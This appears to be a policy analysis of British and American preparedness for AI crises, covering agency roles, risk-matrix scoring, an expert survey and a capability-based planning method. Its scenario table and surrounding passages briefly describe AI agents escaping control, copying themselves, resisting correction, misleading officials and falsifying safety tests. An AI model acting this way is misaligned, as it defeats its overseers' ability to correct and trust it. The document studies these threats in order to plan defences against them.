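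CNAS's recommendations show where it saw gaps in incident response. It wanted AI companies to help update the incident playbooks of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks. It also wanted the AI industry represented in the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a body for exchanging warnings. Its other recommendations were regular joint exercises for officials and companies, a way to review each incident afterwards, and talks with other countries, including adversaries, on real-time response. Most of these measures would help people get to know one another before a crisis, so they would be useful whichever class of crisis came first.

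CNAS proposed making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small evaluation centre in the Commerce Department, the lead agency for AI risks. It also proposed that the National Security Council and the White House science office together run a working group on AI and national security.

The White House took a different approach in June 2026, when it issued an executive order on AI innovation and security and a national security memorandum. Horizon's guide to both documents, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, lists each agency's duties. Under the order, the Treasury leads a clearinghouse that scans software for flaws, checks the findings and decides which repairs to distribute first. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects classified networks, decides which models' cyber abilities make them "covered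 frontier models". CISA issues binding instructions to civilian agencies and helps local governments and infrastructure companies get defensive tools. CAISI's parent agency is only one of those to be consulted. The National Security Council has no role under the order, although the national security adviser reviews several documents under the memorandum.

The Treasury's prominence is surprising, because it had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier. Horizon traces the change to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose cyber abilities alarmed officials. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model. So the division of work reflects the latest scare, much as the American planning scenarios reflected the September 2001 attacks. It might still suit cyberattacks, since banks are an obvious target and the Treasury already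 coordinates their defence, but it is less clearly suited to other crises.

Horizon's guide is a secondary account from the weeks after the two documents appeared, and Horizon was recruiting people for the offices the guide describes. The guide acknowledges that roles change quickly. Neither document assigns a task to the bureau that administers export controls, but within weeks the Commerce Department had used those controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. As Chatham House's study of past crises would suggest, officials in a hurry used a power they already had. Export controls would do little about a dangerous copy of a model running inside the United States.

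Staffing is another weakness. CISA had lost about a third of its people in a year and was on its third acting director. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the order's drafting, has a few dozen staff and had recently lost some who worked on AI. The memorandum contains one promising remedy, a reserve of vetted outside experts. It would ease the shortage of expertise that RAND's players ran into, if the government settled the experts' clearances, contracts and access to models before an emergency.

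### Why receiving a warning is not a response

The British and American governments depend on AI companies for much of their early warning. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates new models, recently including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but ministers had to work with the companies and the American government to keep its access to models before release. In the United States, CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and so is the new framework through which companies can show the government their models early. CNAS expects that voluntary sharing won't be enough as it becomes more costly for companies. It recommends legally protecting whistleblowers and preparing a plan to make testing and information sharing compulsory.

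Narayan told Parliament in October that the British government was considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, could do more about loss of control, including by having organisations identify and report near misses. Such reports would be valuable because there are few serious cases to learn from. Several of the summer's incidents would probably have counted as near misses.

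But a report only starts a response. Suppose a company reports on a Saturday night that one of its agents has copied itself to rented servers in another country. Somebody in government has to read the message that night, judge how serious it is and reach an official who can order the cloud company to act, or a counterpart abroad who can. Afterwards somebody has to check that no copy is still running. A duty to report provides only the message. It could even do some harm if the company feels that it has handed the problem over and the agency believes its job was to file the report, much as Britain's health department did with the lessons of Exercise Alice.

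The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) acknowledges that an incident with AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are built to handle. A company's report after a careful internal investigation helps prevent the next incident but may come too late to help contain the current one. Governments would need one channel for brief alerts within hours and another for full reports later.

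For software flaws, governments already connect warnings to action. The Treasury's clearinghouse is supposed to check each flaw and get the fix to the organisations that need it. In Britain, two pilot programmes used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments, and the government is extending the work. In these cases, whoever receives the warning is also responsible for acting on it and knows what to do. By contrast, a warning that a model is deceiving its operators would go to specialists whose job is to evaluate the model, not to contain it.

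The same gap affects firefighters and paramedics. In November the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on tests of four major chatbots. According to Carey (2026), in *GAO*, all four produced plans for mass-casualty attacks and attacks on the electricity grid. The finding does not establish that the plans would have worked. A senator plans a hearing in January.

If someone carried out an attack plan from a chatbot, ambulance crews would treat the same injuries as in any other attack, so they mostly need general preparation: practice at sorting large numbers of casualties, and ways to keep working when the power is off. The tests give smaller towns a reason to rehearse this, because an attacker with less skill and no organisation may choose a target nearby. The preparation specific to AI starts before the attack, because the company behind the chatbot may have a record of someone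 asking for such a plan days earlier. For that record to help, the company has to notice it and tell the police, and the police have to warn emergency responders.

### An attack on a British department

A cyberattack tested Britain's arrangements in the last week of November, when it hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and many other benefits. The department took several online services down as a precaution and worked with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre to investigate the attack and restore them (Martin, 2026, *British government takes services offline following 'cyber incident'*). The department still paid pensions and benefits.

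Four days after the attack, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled it, citing the speed and nature of the activity. Martin (2026) points out in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack itself. Officials may have known more than they said. The online services were still down on 1 December, and the government had not said when they would return.

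So far this is a fairly good result for general preparation. Ordinary cyber responders disconnected the systems and kept the payments going without needing to know what part AI had played. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, stressed that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. If that continues, routine maintenance and the usual response will remain the right defence, but at a much higher volume. The centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase could come from organisations getting better at recognising AI, but almost certainly not all of it.

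Burnham left open whether criminals directed the attack or an agent was acting with nobody in control, and general preparation may not be enough in the second case. If criminals directed it, police can look for them, and negotiators or sanctions may have some effect. If nobody controlled the agent, disconnecting one department would leave it free to continue elsewhere, and officials would need the plan they began developing this autumn. AI capabilities are also advancing while they work on that plan. The AI Security Institute found that by February the length of cyber task that AI can complete on its own was doubling in less than five months, and that models released since then are improving faster. At that pace, a plan that takes ten months to write will have to deal with agents capable of tasks at least four times as long as when the work began.

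### Crises that fall between departments

The last of the five questions is the hardest for any single department to answer, because each can describe its own duties accurately even when some tasks belong to none of them.

| Question | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Do public plans cover AI crises? | Cyberattacks that use AI; AI as a chronic risk. Loss of control was in one department's own register | Mainly AI-enabled cyberattacks |
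| Who leads? | One lead department, with a larger Cabinet Office role in the biggest crises. Ministers named no lead for AI agents in October 2026 | The Treasury, NSA and CISA divide the cyber work, with White House coordination. The June 2026 directives establish no single lead for AI crises |
| Who receives warnings? | The National Cyber Security Centre for cyberattacks; the AI Security Institute through its tests | The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws; CAISI and others through voluntary arrangements |
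| Who has a plan for acting on them? | Cyber responders. A plan for harmful AI agents is in development | CISA has playbooks for cyber incidents |
| What falls between departments? | Loss of control, until the new plan is ready; power concentration | The link between AI warnings and biological response; loss of control; power concentration |

Britain has more to build on for biological attack than for any other class of AI crisis. It has a 2023 biological security strategy, a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. In September Narayan told Parliament that £115 million from the defence budget would pay for two more programmes, one for AI biosecurity and the other for responding to incidents involving AI agents. Almost all of the £1.83 billion would also be useful in a natural epidemic. The £115 million is for filling gaps, including the lack of connection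 between people who study AI models and people who study diseases.

In the United States that connection looks weaker. CAISI's remit includes testing models for dangerous biological knowledge, and the national laboratories have deep expertise in biological weapons. But the June directives are mostly about cybersecurity, and the executive order gives no task to the Energy Department, which oversees the laboratories. Horizon expects that a shock in biology like the one Mythos caused in cybersecurity would involve a different set of offices. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks such a shock may come soon, though many others are sceptical. If Ball is right, those offices would be learning about AI during an outbreak.

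Britain now has more formal planning for loss of control than the United States. Its ministers have said publicly that such an incident could happen, assigned agencies to plan for it and provided some funding. The duties listed in Horizon's guide do not include containing a model that has escaped. American officials would probably treat an escape first as a cyber intrusion, with CISA defending networks and the FBI investigating, and that might be enough for a weak agent. CNAS had called for contingency plans for AI risk scenarios, including malfunctions that cause massive damage. Such plans would be the obvious place to decide who acts when there is no human attacker.

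Neither country's published plans deal with power concentration as a crisis. Britain's new register entry on democratic interference comes closest. It covers attacks on election systems, intimidation of candidates and voters, leaks of hacked material and foreign interference, so it would help if somebody used AI to steal an election. It is less relevant to a leader already in office who uses AI to escape the usual checks. The *Chronic risks analysis* considers powerful technology companies, but it describes a fairly mild abuse of power, in which companies threaten to move abroad unless the government cuts taxes and regulation.

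In the United States, the June memorandum directs the Department of War to review its rules on autonomous weapons and to find ways to buy frontier models faster. The review could limit how far machines replace soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order, but the executive branch is reviewing limits on itself. Responsibility for a plan against the abuse of executive power needs to lie outside the executive, with a legislature or the courts. CNAS proposed that Congress receive regular reports on emerging AI risks and options for dealing with them. The proposal was meant for national security, but legislators could also use the reports to learn early which human decisions the government was handing to machines.

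## Ranking AI threats by likelihood and harm

No government can close all of these gaps at once, so officials have to decide which threats to address first. The standard method is to estimate each threat's likelihood and harm, then give priority to threats that score high on both. Britain does this for threats ranging from floods to armed conflict in the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified assessment behind its public risk register. But for the most serious AI crises, estimates of likelihood vary too widely to place a threat on the government's likelihood scale.

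### How Britain scores a risk

Each department first looks for serious risks in its own policy area, then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each one. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines this scenario as the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely versions. According to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the scenario is a subjective judgement that falls somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one.

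Judging the worst plausible case is difficult for a new kind of threat. Suppose a department had to write a scenario for an AI agent that escapes its operators' control. Engineers might shut the agent down within a weekend, or copies of it might disrupt hospitals for months. These two versions would get very different scores, and the few mild incidents so far are not enough to establish which is the worst plausible case.

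Officials then score the scenario's impact from 1 to 5, and each step up means ten times as much harm. They consider harm to human welfare, the economy, essential services, the environment, public behaviour, security and international relations.

They also score likelihood from 1 to 5. In 2021 the Lords committee reported that each step on this scale was also tenfold, but the bands now in use are narrower. Staffordshire Prepared (2026), the emergency planning partnership for one English county, lists them as below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1 per cent, 1 to 5 per cent, 5 to 25 per cent, and above 25 per cent. The national register puts its new cyberattack risks in the fourth band, 5 to 25 per cent.

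The two scores place the risk on a matrix of impact against likelihood. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) points out that a pandemic and the loss of drinking water are the most severe risks in the 2026 register, because both combine a potentially catastrophic impact with a high likelihood. The government's scientific advisers and panels of outside experts review the scores before ministers approve them.

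Sources differ on how far ahead officials look. The Lords committee found in 2021 that they considered only the next two years, and Mengesha and colleagues still gave that figure in 2026. But a minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, agreed in January 2023 that the main focus was on the next five years (Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023)). The Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report, which is the better guide to current practice, gives two to five years. The range probably means officials use a shorter period for some risks, such as deliberate attacks, than for others.

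A longer horizon is only a partial answer for AI. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat in 2021, defended the two-year period to the Lords committee, arguing that uncertainty grows the further ahead officials look. If the length of cyber task that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it would double a dozen times in five years. With a five-year horizon, officials would have to estimate what people might do with systems very different from any that exist, but with a two-year horizon they would miss those systems altogether.

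Mengesha and colleagues write that the assessment also excludes risks that officials judge less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, citing the Lords committee and a critical 2018 article by the security scholar David Blagden. They argue that this threshold and the short time horizon together exclude the novel, uncertain risks that advanced AI creates.

### Criticism of the matrix

The Lords committee concluded that the matrix could mislead officials and give them false confidence, mainly because of the likelihood scores. For risks with no statistical record, such as many deliberate attacks, the committee thought likelihood estimates could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Each likelihood band is about five times the one below it, so that uncertainty could move a risk by one or two bands. Vallance, then chief scientific adviser, warned that officials calculate likelihood differently for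 malicious and accidental risks, which could skew planning and funding. An AI-enabled cyberattack is malicious and a loss of control may be accidental, so comparing them raises this problem.

The impact scores also have problems. John Beddington, an earlier chief scientific adviser, told the committee that averaging the scores for different kinds of harm produced a meaningless number. Averaging could understate the harm from power concentration, for example. Suppose a leader used AI to escape the ordinary checks on power without bloodshed, and officials gave this scenario a 5 for security and a 1 for each of the other six kinds of harm. The average would be about 1.6, lower than for a storm that scored 2 on everything.

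Another complaint was that officials assess each risk separately. Jim Hall, who studies infrastructure, described tests in which 40 per cent of simulated electricity failures led to failures in other systems. Hall's work on flooding found that 15 per cent of homes were at risk, but 60 per cent depended on infrastructure that was at risk. An AI model that thousands of organisations use could create similar links between services that share no pipes or cables, and planners may not know about these links until the model fails.

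Blagden told the committee that officials kept adding risks to the list or broadening its categories because they did not want to be proven wrong. Peter Ricketts, a former national security adviser, thought that the 38 risks in the 2020 public register gave little guidance on priorities. Broad categories could be especially unhelpful for AI. If officials counted an escaped AI agent as a kind of cyberattack, they would give it a likelihood score and a response plan designed for human attackers.

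The committee wanted to keep the matrix and add a second one comparing each risk's impact with the country's vulnerability to it. It also recommended several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms, a five-year horizon with annual updates, and 15-year assessments for the most serious and least predictable risks. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method in 2023, likewise recommended a wider range of scenarios and more attention to the connections between risks, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

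A more unusual proposal was to group risks by how governments should manage them, using a system by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use versions of it. One of Renn's groups is for risks whose size and likelihood are both highly uncertain, and another is for risks whose damage would be lasting and irreversible. Loss of control over AI could belong in either. Officials could then decide that a threat needs close monitoring and a fallback plan without first deciding whether it is more likely than a flood.

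In March 2022 the government agreed with the "spirit" of the committee's report (Cabinet Office, *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*, 2022). It has since made several of the changes. Officials now look further ahead, update risks on a rolling basis and publish more about the consequences that different risks share. The choice between one scenario and several still depends on the Cabinet Office's review, whose results will apply from 2027. A new Lords committee on national resilience has taken up the connections between risks again, according to the Hazards Forum (2026).

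Using several scenarios would fix part of the problem with the escaped agent, because the weekend version and the months-long version could each have a score. But officials would then have to estimate two likelihoods instead of one, with no better evidence for either. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* has the same difficulty. It adds a 30-year outlook and an assessment of the country's capabilities, both of which the British critics would have welcomed, but its likelihood ratings still start from historical data.

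### Asking 272 experts

When a threat has no past cases to count, officials can ask experts about it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

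For each risk in their own field, the experts estimated how likely it was to cause each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they took "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. The experts also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it.

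These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
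| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

This is barely a ranking, because only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate the first risk from the fifth, and the intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap. The order also changed with the question. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns across the whole list, cyberattacks and weapons came first with 27 per cent and power centralization second with 24 per cent. Overreliance on AI was eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity.

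The list also doesn't match the four crisis classes. Cyberattacks share an entry with biological weapons, so the study can't establish which of the two deserves more money. Loss of control is divided between dangerous capabilities and AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. The experts gave the latter about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe without new measures. Power centralization includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is mostly a chronic problem. A planner would have to ask the experts again, using scenarios specific enough to plan for.

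The experts agreed much more about who was vulnerable than about how severe the harm would be. On vulnerability and responsibility, they agreed most at the extremes. For example, they largely agreed that the public and AI users were highly vulnerable, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI were mainly responsible. They differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was, especially for dangerous capabilities, conflicting goals and power centralization, where there are no past cases on which to base an estimate. The intervals in the table understate this disagreement because they measure the uncertainty in the panel's average rather than how much individual experts differed.

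The averages may be too high. Some of the experts volunteered through a public form, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Each expert also estimated probabilities only for risks in their own field, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) do. However, superforecasters earned that record mostly on more ordinary questions. The survey also ended before this year's escapes from test environments and the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks, so the same experts might well give higher figures today.

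Saeri and colleagues cite much lower estimates from forecasting tournaments, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Much of the gap comes from the definition of catastrophe, since the threshold was about 800 million deaths in one of the tournaments and only a million deaths, or a large financial loss, in the survey. The tournament estimates also differ by a factor of 35. Forecasters in one tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI over the century at roughly 3 per cent.

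The survey's averages for the five leading risks would all fall in the 5 to 25 per cent band on the British matrix. If their impact were rated catastrophic, they would occupy the same position as a pandemic. The tournament estimates would fall in the lowest two bands but still exceed the reported floor, because even 0.01 per cent over the seven or eight years to 2030 is more than 1 in 100,000 a year. So the floor probably does not keep AI catastrophe off the register, but officials who accepted the tournament figures could put it near the bottom.

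### When the numbers cannot decide

An invented example shows how this uncertainty affects a ranking. Threat A is a large AI-enabled cyberattack that would cost £10 billion. Estimates of its likelihood are fairly close together because attacks of this general kind are familiar. Threat B is a loss of control that would cost £500 billion, and estimates of its likelihood differ by a factor of 100.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
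|---|---|---|
| Probability in any year | 1–2% | 0.01–1% |
| Loss if it happens | £10 billion | £500 billion |
| Expected loss per year | £100–200 million | £50 million–£5 billion |
| Probability over five years | About 5–10% | About 0.05–5% |
| Likelihood band on the British scale | Third or fourth | First, second or third |

A threat's expected loss is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. If B's probability is at the bottom of its range, A's expected loss is two to four times B's. If B's probability is at the top, B's expected loss is 25 to 50 times A's, so the data are not precise enough to determine which threat ranks first.

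Using the middle of B's range as a compromise requires choosing how to calculate it. The halfway point between the two ends is about 0.5 per cent, which gives an expected loss of £2.5 billion. If each tenfold step counts equally, as on the British impact scale, the middle is 0.1 per cent and the expected loss is £500 million. Both calculations put B first, but only because they give real weight to the higher estimates. An official with good reason to believe the lowest estimate should put A first.

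Even with a correct ranking of threats, a government deciding what to fund would need to know how much each measure would reduce the harm. Suppose that for the same money it could halve the harm from A or reduce the harm from B by 1 per cent. Preparing for A would then save £50 million to £100 million a year on average, and preparing for B would save between £500,000 and £50 million. Preparing for A would be at least as good a use of the money whatever B's probability, even though B might be by far the larger threat. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask how well particular measures would work, so their list ranks dangers but not spending options.

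### Why rank at all

Officials still have to rank threats to some extent. A team that spends the year preparing for a biological attack has no time to prepare for other threats, and officials who divide a budget equally among threats are judging that each deserves the same amount.

Mengesha and colleagues give their scenarios equal weights, which they concede is itself a kind of weighting. Because they aim for eight scenarios in each of the four classes, a cyberattack with AI counts for about as much as a seizure of power with AI, although attackers are already using AI against British organisations and a seizure of power with AI has no clear precedent. Explicit weights would bring back the forecasts that the method is meant to avoid, but equal weights also imply a forecast, which is harder to see because it is unstated.

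Publishing a numerical estimate at least lets critics challenge it. The Lords committee could compare the register's very low estimate of deaths from new infectious diseases with the actual toll of Covid-19, although nobody had corrected the published figure in time. Estimates are more useful when somebody has the job of challenging them, as the independently chaired expert panels now do. Regular deadlines for reassessing risks also help. Gideon Henderson, then the environment department's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that officials should watch risks continuously, but that without a fixed date for reassessment nothing would force anyone to act.

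Ranking is good enough when the ranges do not overlap, or when the order would not change what officials do. It should work for ordinary AI-enabled cyberattacks, because there are now enough of them to count. Officials can reasonably decide whether water companies or police systems need attention first, provided they revise the order as new reports arrive. Updating it every two years would be much too slow, because the number of reported attacks can multiply within months.

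Rough numbers are also good enough for deciding which threats belong on the list. In the survey, experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic measures. If they were ten times too pessimistic about AI that pursues conflicting goals, their estimate without new measures would fall from about 17 per cent to 1.7 per cent, still in the middle band of the British scale. That is a reasonable case for putting loss of control on the national register as an acute risk, but it gives little basis for ranking it above or below a pandemic.

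The estimates are not good enough to decide how to divide money among loss of control, biological attack and power concentration. Officials should instead publish a range for each of these threats, with the reasons for both ends and the evidence that would narrow it. They can then work out how likely a threat would have to be to justify a measure's cost, and look first for measures worth having at either end of the range.

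## Comparing threats by the capabilities a response would need

Officials can look for measures that would help in many crises without first ranking the threats. They list a varied set of crises, work out what the government would have to do in each, and see which actions recur. This is capability-based planning, which military planners adopted because they could not predict which war they would fight next.

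### From defence planning to robust decisions

Davis's 2002 RAND study for the Pentagon, *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, defines capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. Much American planning before then had started from one enemy and one detailed scenario. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) adds that the main flaw in that approach was relying on single scenarios, and that thinking about particular enemies was still useful.

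Davis began with 15 possible conflicts, from a North Korean invasion of South Korea to attacks on drug traffickers in Latin America. Davis then identified seven missions that cut across them and divided each mission into the parts that all have to work. To halt an invading army, for example, the United States has to bring in forces, set up command and surveillance, get past the air defences and attack the army. An army that meets little resistance can advance 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so stopping it within 100 kilometres requires nearly all of those parts to be ready on the first day.

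Davis deliberately left open how to get past the air defences, since stealth aircraft or long-range missiles might work equally well. The list also omits capabilities the armed forces would build anyway, such as control of the skies, because a defence secretary doesn't need to ask for them. A minister preparing for AI crises can likewise assume there will be ambulances and concentrate on capabilities nobody would otherwise provide.

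A year later, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) described robust decision making, a related method for deep uncertainty. Analysts use a computer model to generate hundreds or even millions of scenarios, then look for a strategy that does reasonably well in most of them. Suppose one plan is the best in the future officials expect, but in another future it costs £30 billion more than the best alternative. A second plan is never the best, but its cost is always within £5 billion of the best plan's. Robust decision making favours the second plan.

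Lempert and colleagues also test their own conclusions by using a computer to search for futures in which a promising strategy fails. When they applied the method to a century of global economic development, they found no robust fixed strategy and turned to strategies that change as new information arrives.

Mengesha and colleagues apply both ideas to AI, but without a computer model or an automated search for failures. They also rate capabilities one at a time, so their results cover individual measures rather than whole strategies.

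### Step 1: choosing scenarios for variety

For each crisis class, Mengesha and colleagues pick three features that a crisis can either have or lack. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and they look for a published scenario to fit each one. For loss of control, the features are whether the AI system is concentrated in a few places or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the system has gone through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable and uses the new ability to improve further. The grid looks like this, with examples invented here for illustration:

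| Where the AI system is | Harm | Self-improvement? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Tangible | No | The system running a national power grid resists correction and causes blackouts |
| Concentrated | Tangible | Yes | A model that has redesigned itself takes over its developer's automated factories |
| Concentrated | Intangible | No | A ministry's AI adviser systematically misleads the officials who rely on it |
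| Concentrated | Intangible | Yes | A research model falsifies safety tests so that its successors keep its goals |
| Widespread | Tangible | No | A faulty agent disrupts supplies at thousands of hospitals |
| Widespread | Tangible | Yes | Copies of an agent shut down water systems and learn to defeat each repair |
| Widespread | Intangible | No | Millions of personal assistants corrupt the records they manage |
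| Widespread | Intangible | Yes | Self-improving agents run financial markets in ways that nobody can follow or reverse |

For the other classes, Mengesha and colleagues choose among features such as whether somebody intended the outcome, whether the people using the AI were authorized to, and whether a human had to approve the decisive action.

Varied scenarios are meant to include at least one that resembles whatever happens, even if nobody can tell in advance which one. Lempert and colleagues illustrate this with an exercise from 1893, when the American Press Association asked 74 well-known commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One expected most businesses to communicate by electric transmission, and another expected three hours to be a long working day. Nobody in 1893 could have known whom to believe, but a reader who took the whole collection seriously would have been less surprised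 by the 1990s than one who believed only a single commentator.

A fixed grid also corrects for people's preferences in stories. Research on decision-making suggests that people prefer stories about a single dramatic event to ones in which small changes accumulate. Without a grid, planners might write eight versions of the blackout and never think of the corrupted records. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* adds that scenario-building helps officials find the plans they are least likely to regret.

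However, the grid only guarantees that scenarios vary in the features it includes. Mengesha and colleagues use six features across the four classes but leave out speed, which largely determines whether a government can improvise a response. When several scenarios fit the same combination of features, they choose the more severe, so their library leans towards extreme cases. The library is also incomplete, since four full grids would contain 32 scenarios and the paper reports 28 in one place and 29 in another.

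### Steps 2 and 3: defining and rating capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues list 65 capabilities, which they build by applying functions, such as "contain", to 11 targets, such as deployed systems. They took four of the targets from an earlier study of AI governance and added seven that an emergency response might need to act on.

They then rate each capability against each scenario. An invented example is the capability to cut off a deployed system, rated against the grid's hospital scenario. In that scenario, a software update on Monday morning causes an AI purchasing agent to change hospitals' orders and hide the changes. That evening a few pharmacists notice wrong deliveries. At noon on Tuesday the company behind the agent tells the government that it can't correct the fault. Hospitals begin to run out of medicines on Thursday, and patients die the following week.

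The rater first decides when the government would use the capability. This is the earliest time that meets three conditions: the crisis has created a need for the capability, a well-meaning government that already had it would know about the need and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. The government doesn't yet know about the need on Monday evening but does by noon on Tuesday, so the rater judges the effects of a cut-off at noon on Tuesday.

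| Criterion | Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | 0 or 1 | 1 | The agent is changing orders and the company can't correct it |
| Effectiveness (E) | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) | 3 | A cut-off on Tuesday prevents most of the shortages |
| Necessary (N) | 0 or 1 | 1 | Thousands of hospitals could not each find and disconnect the agent in time |
| Side effects (X) | 1 (money and effort only) to 3 (severe) | 2 | Hospitals go back to ordering by telephone, which delays some treatment |
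| Deployable without preparation (D) | 0 or 1 | 0 | Officials have no list of the agent's users and no clear power to order a cut-off |

The rater judges whether the government could improvise the cut-off by the last point before waiting would make it less effective or more harmful, which in this case is Wednesday night. That gives an unprepared government about a day and a half to find the users and the legal power, which is probably still too little time.

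Some of these ratings are open to dispute. If the company could switch off every copy of the agent within an hour, the government's cut-off would have a substitute and N would be 0. Mengesha and colleagues ask raters to write down such assumptions and their reasons before giving a score. They also tell raters to assume that earlier steps in the response are missing and later ones work. In the example, raters would assume that no monitoring system raised the alarm on Monday, but that somebody will be able to restore the hospitals' ordering afterwards.

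### Step 4: turning ratings into priorities

A government then chooses a decision rule that fits its aims and counts the scenarios in which each capability satisfies it. Two of the rules are:

No-regret score = |{s : A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2}|

Worst-case score = |{s : N = 1, E ≥ 2, S = 3}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of", and s stands for a scenario. S is the scenario's severity, which is 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to humanity's existence. The no-regret score is the number of scenarios in which a capability is relevant, at least partly effective and free of severe side effects. The worst-case score is the number of existential scenarios in which it is at least partly effective and has no substitute. Mengesha and colleagues also define a looser insurance rule that includes global catastrophes, but report results for the stricter version.

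Dividing by the number of scenarios turns a count into a share. The five rules in the pilot treat the hospital cut-off differently, if it counts as a national crisis:

| Rule | Condition | Does the hospital cut-off count? |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Yes |
| Decisive only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Yes |
| Do no harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | No, because it delays treatment |
| No substitute | N = 1, E ≥ 2 | Yes |
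| Worst case | N = 1, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | No, because the crisis is national |

Mengesha and colleagues aim for "no-regret" capabilities, which are useful in any future and never backfire, but the formula does not exclude capabilities that do harm. A capability that helped in 20 scenarios and did severe harm in 8 would score 20, and would rank above one that helped in 19 and harmed nobody. That may be acceptable if officials can recognise the 8 harmful scenarios in time and hold back. For a power that officials might use in a panic, it would be safer to require X ≤ 2 in every scenario where they might use it.

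None of the five rules includes D, so a capability that any competent government could improvise can rank first. Officials should remove such capabilities from the list before spending money on the rest. Removing them makes little difference in the pilot, because Mengesha and colleagues judge that all but one of the capabilities they rated generally need preparation. It would matter more in a full list of 65 that included familiar emergency work.

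### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Members of their team did the rating, and no capability had more than two ratings. The team also tried language models as raters, which could make a full study feasible once someone has checked the models' ratings against experts' ratings. They present all the results as illustrations of the method.

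The result most relevant to governments is the preparation gap in each class:

| Crisis class | Preparation gap |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62% |
| Power concentration | 57% |
| AI-enabled biological attack | 38% |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | 36% |

Mengesha and colleagues appear to calculate these percentages from all the pairs of a capability and a scenario in a class, including pairs in which the crisis does not call for the capability. They take the share of pairs in which the crisis calls for the capability and subtract the share in which the crisis calls for it and the government could improvise it. For loss of control, the government would need the capability and be unable to improvise it in about 62 of every 100 pairs. The gap would be larger as a share of the capabilities needed. If 80 of the 100 pairs involved a need, the government would be unable to improvise the capability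 in 62 of those 80, or 78 per cent. On the same assumption, the figure for biological attacks would be about 48 per cent.

Responses to all four classes of threat need about equally broad capabilities, so the difference between the classes comes mainly from what governments can improvise. Health and cyber agencies already have staff and procedures that would be useful in an AI crisis in their own field. No comparable agencies exist for loss of control or power concentration. This pattern matches what British and American plans cover, which makes the order of the classes more believable than the exact figures.

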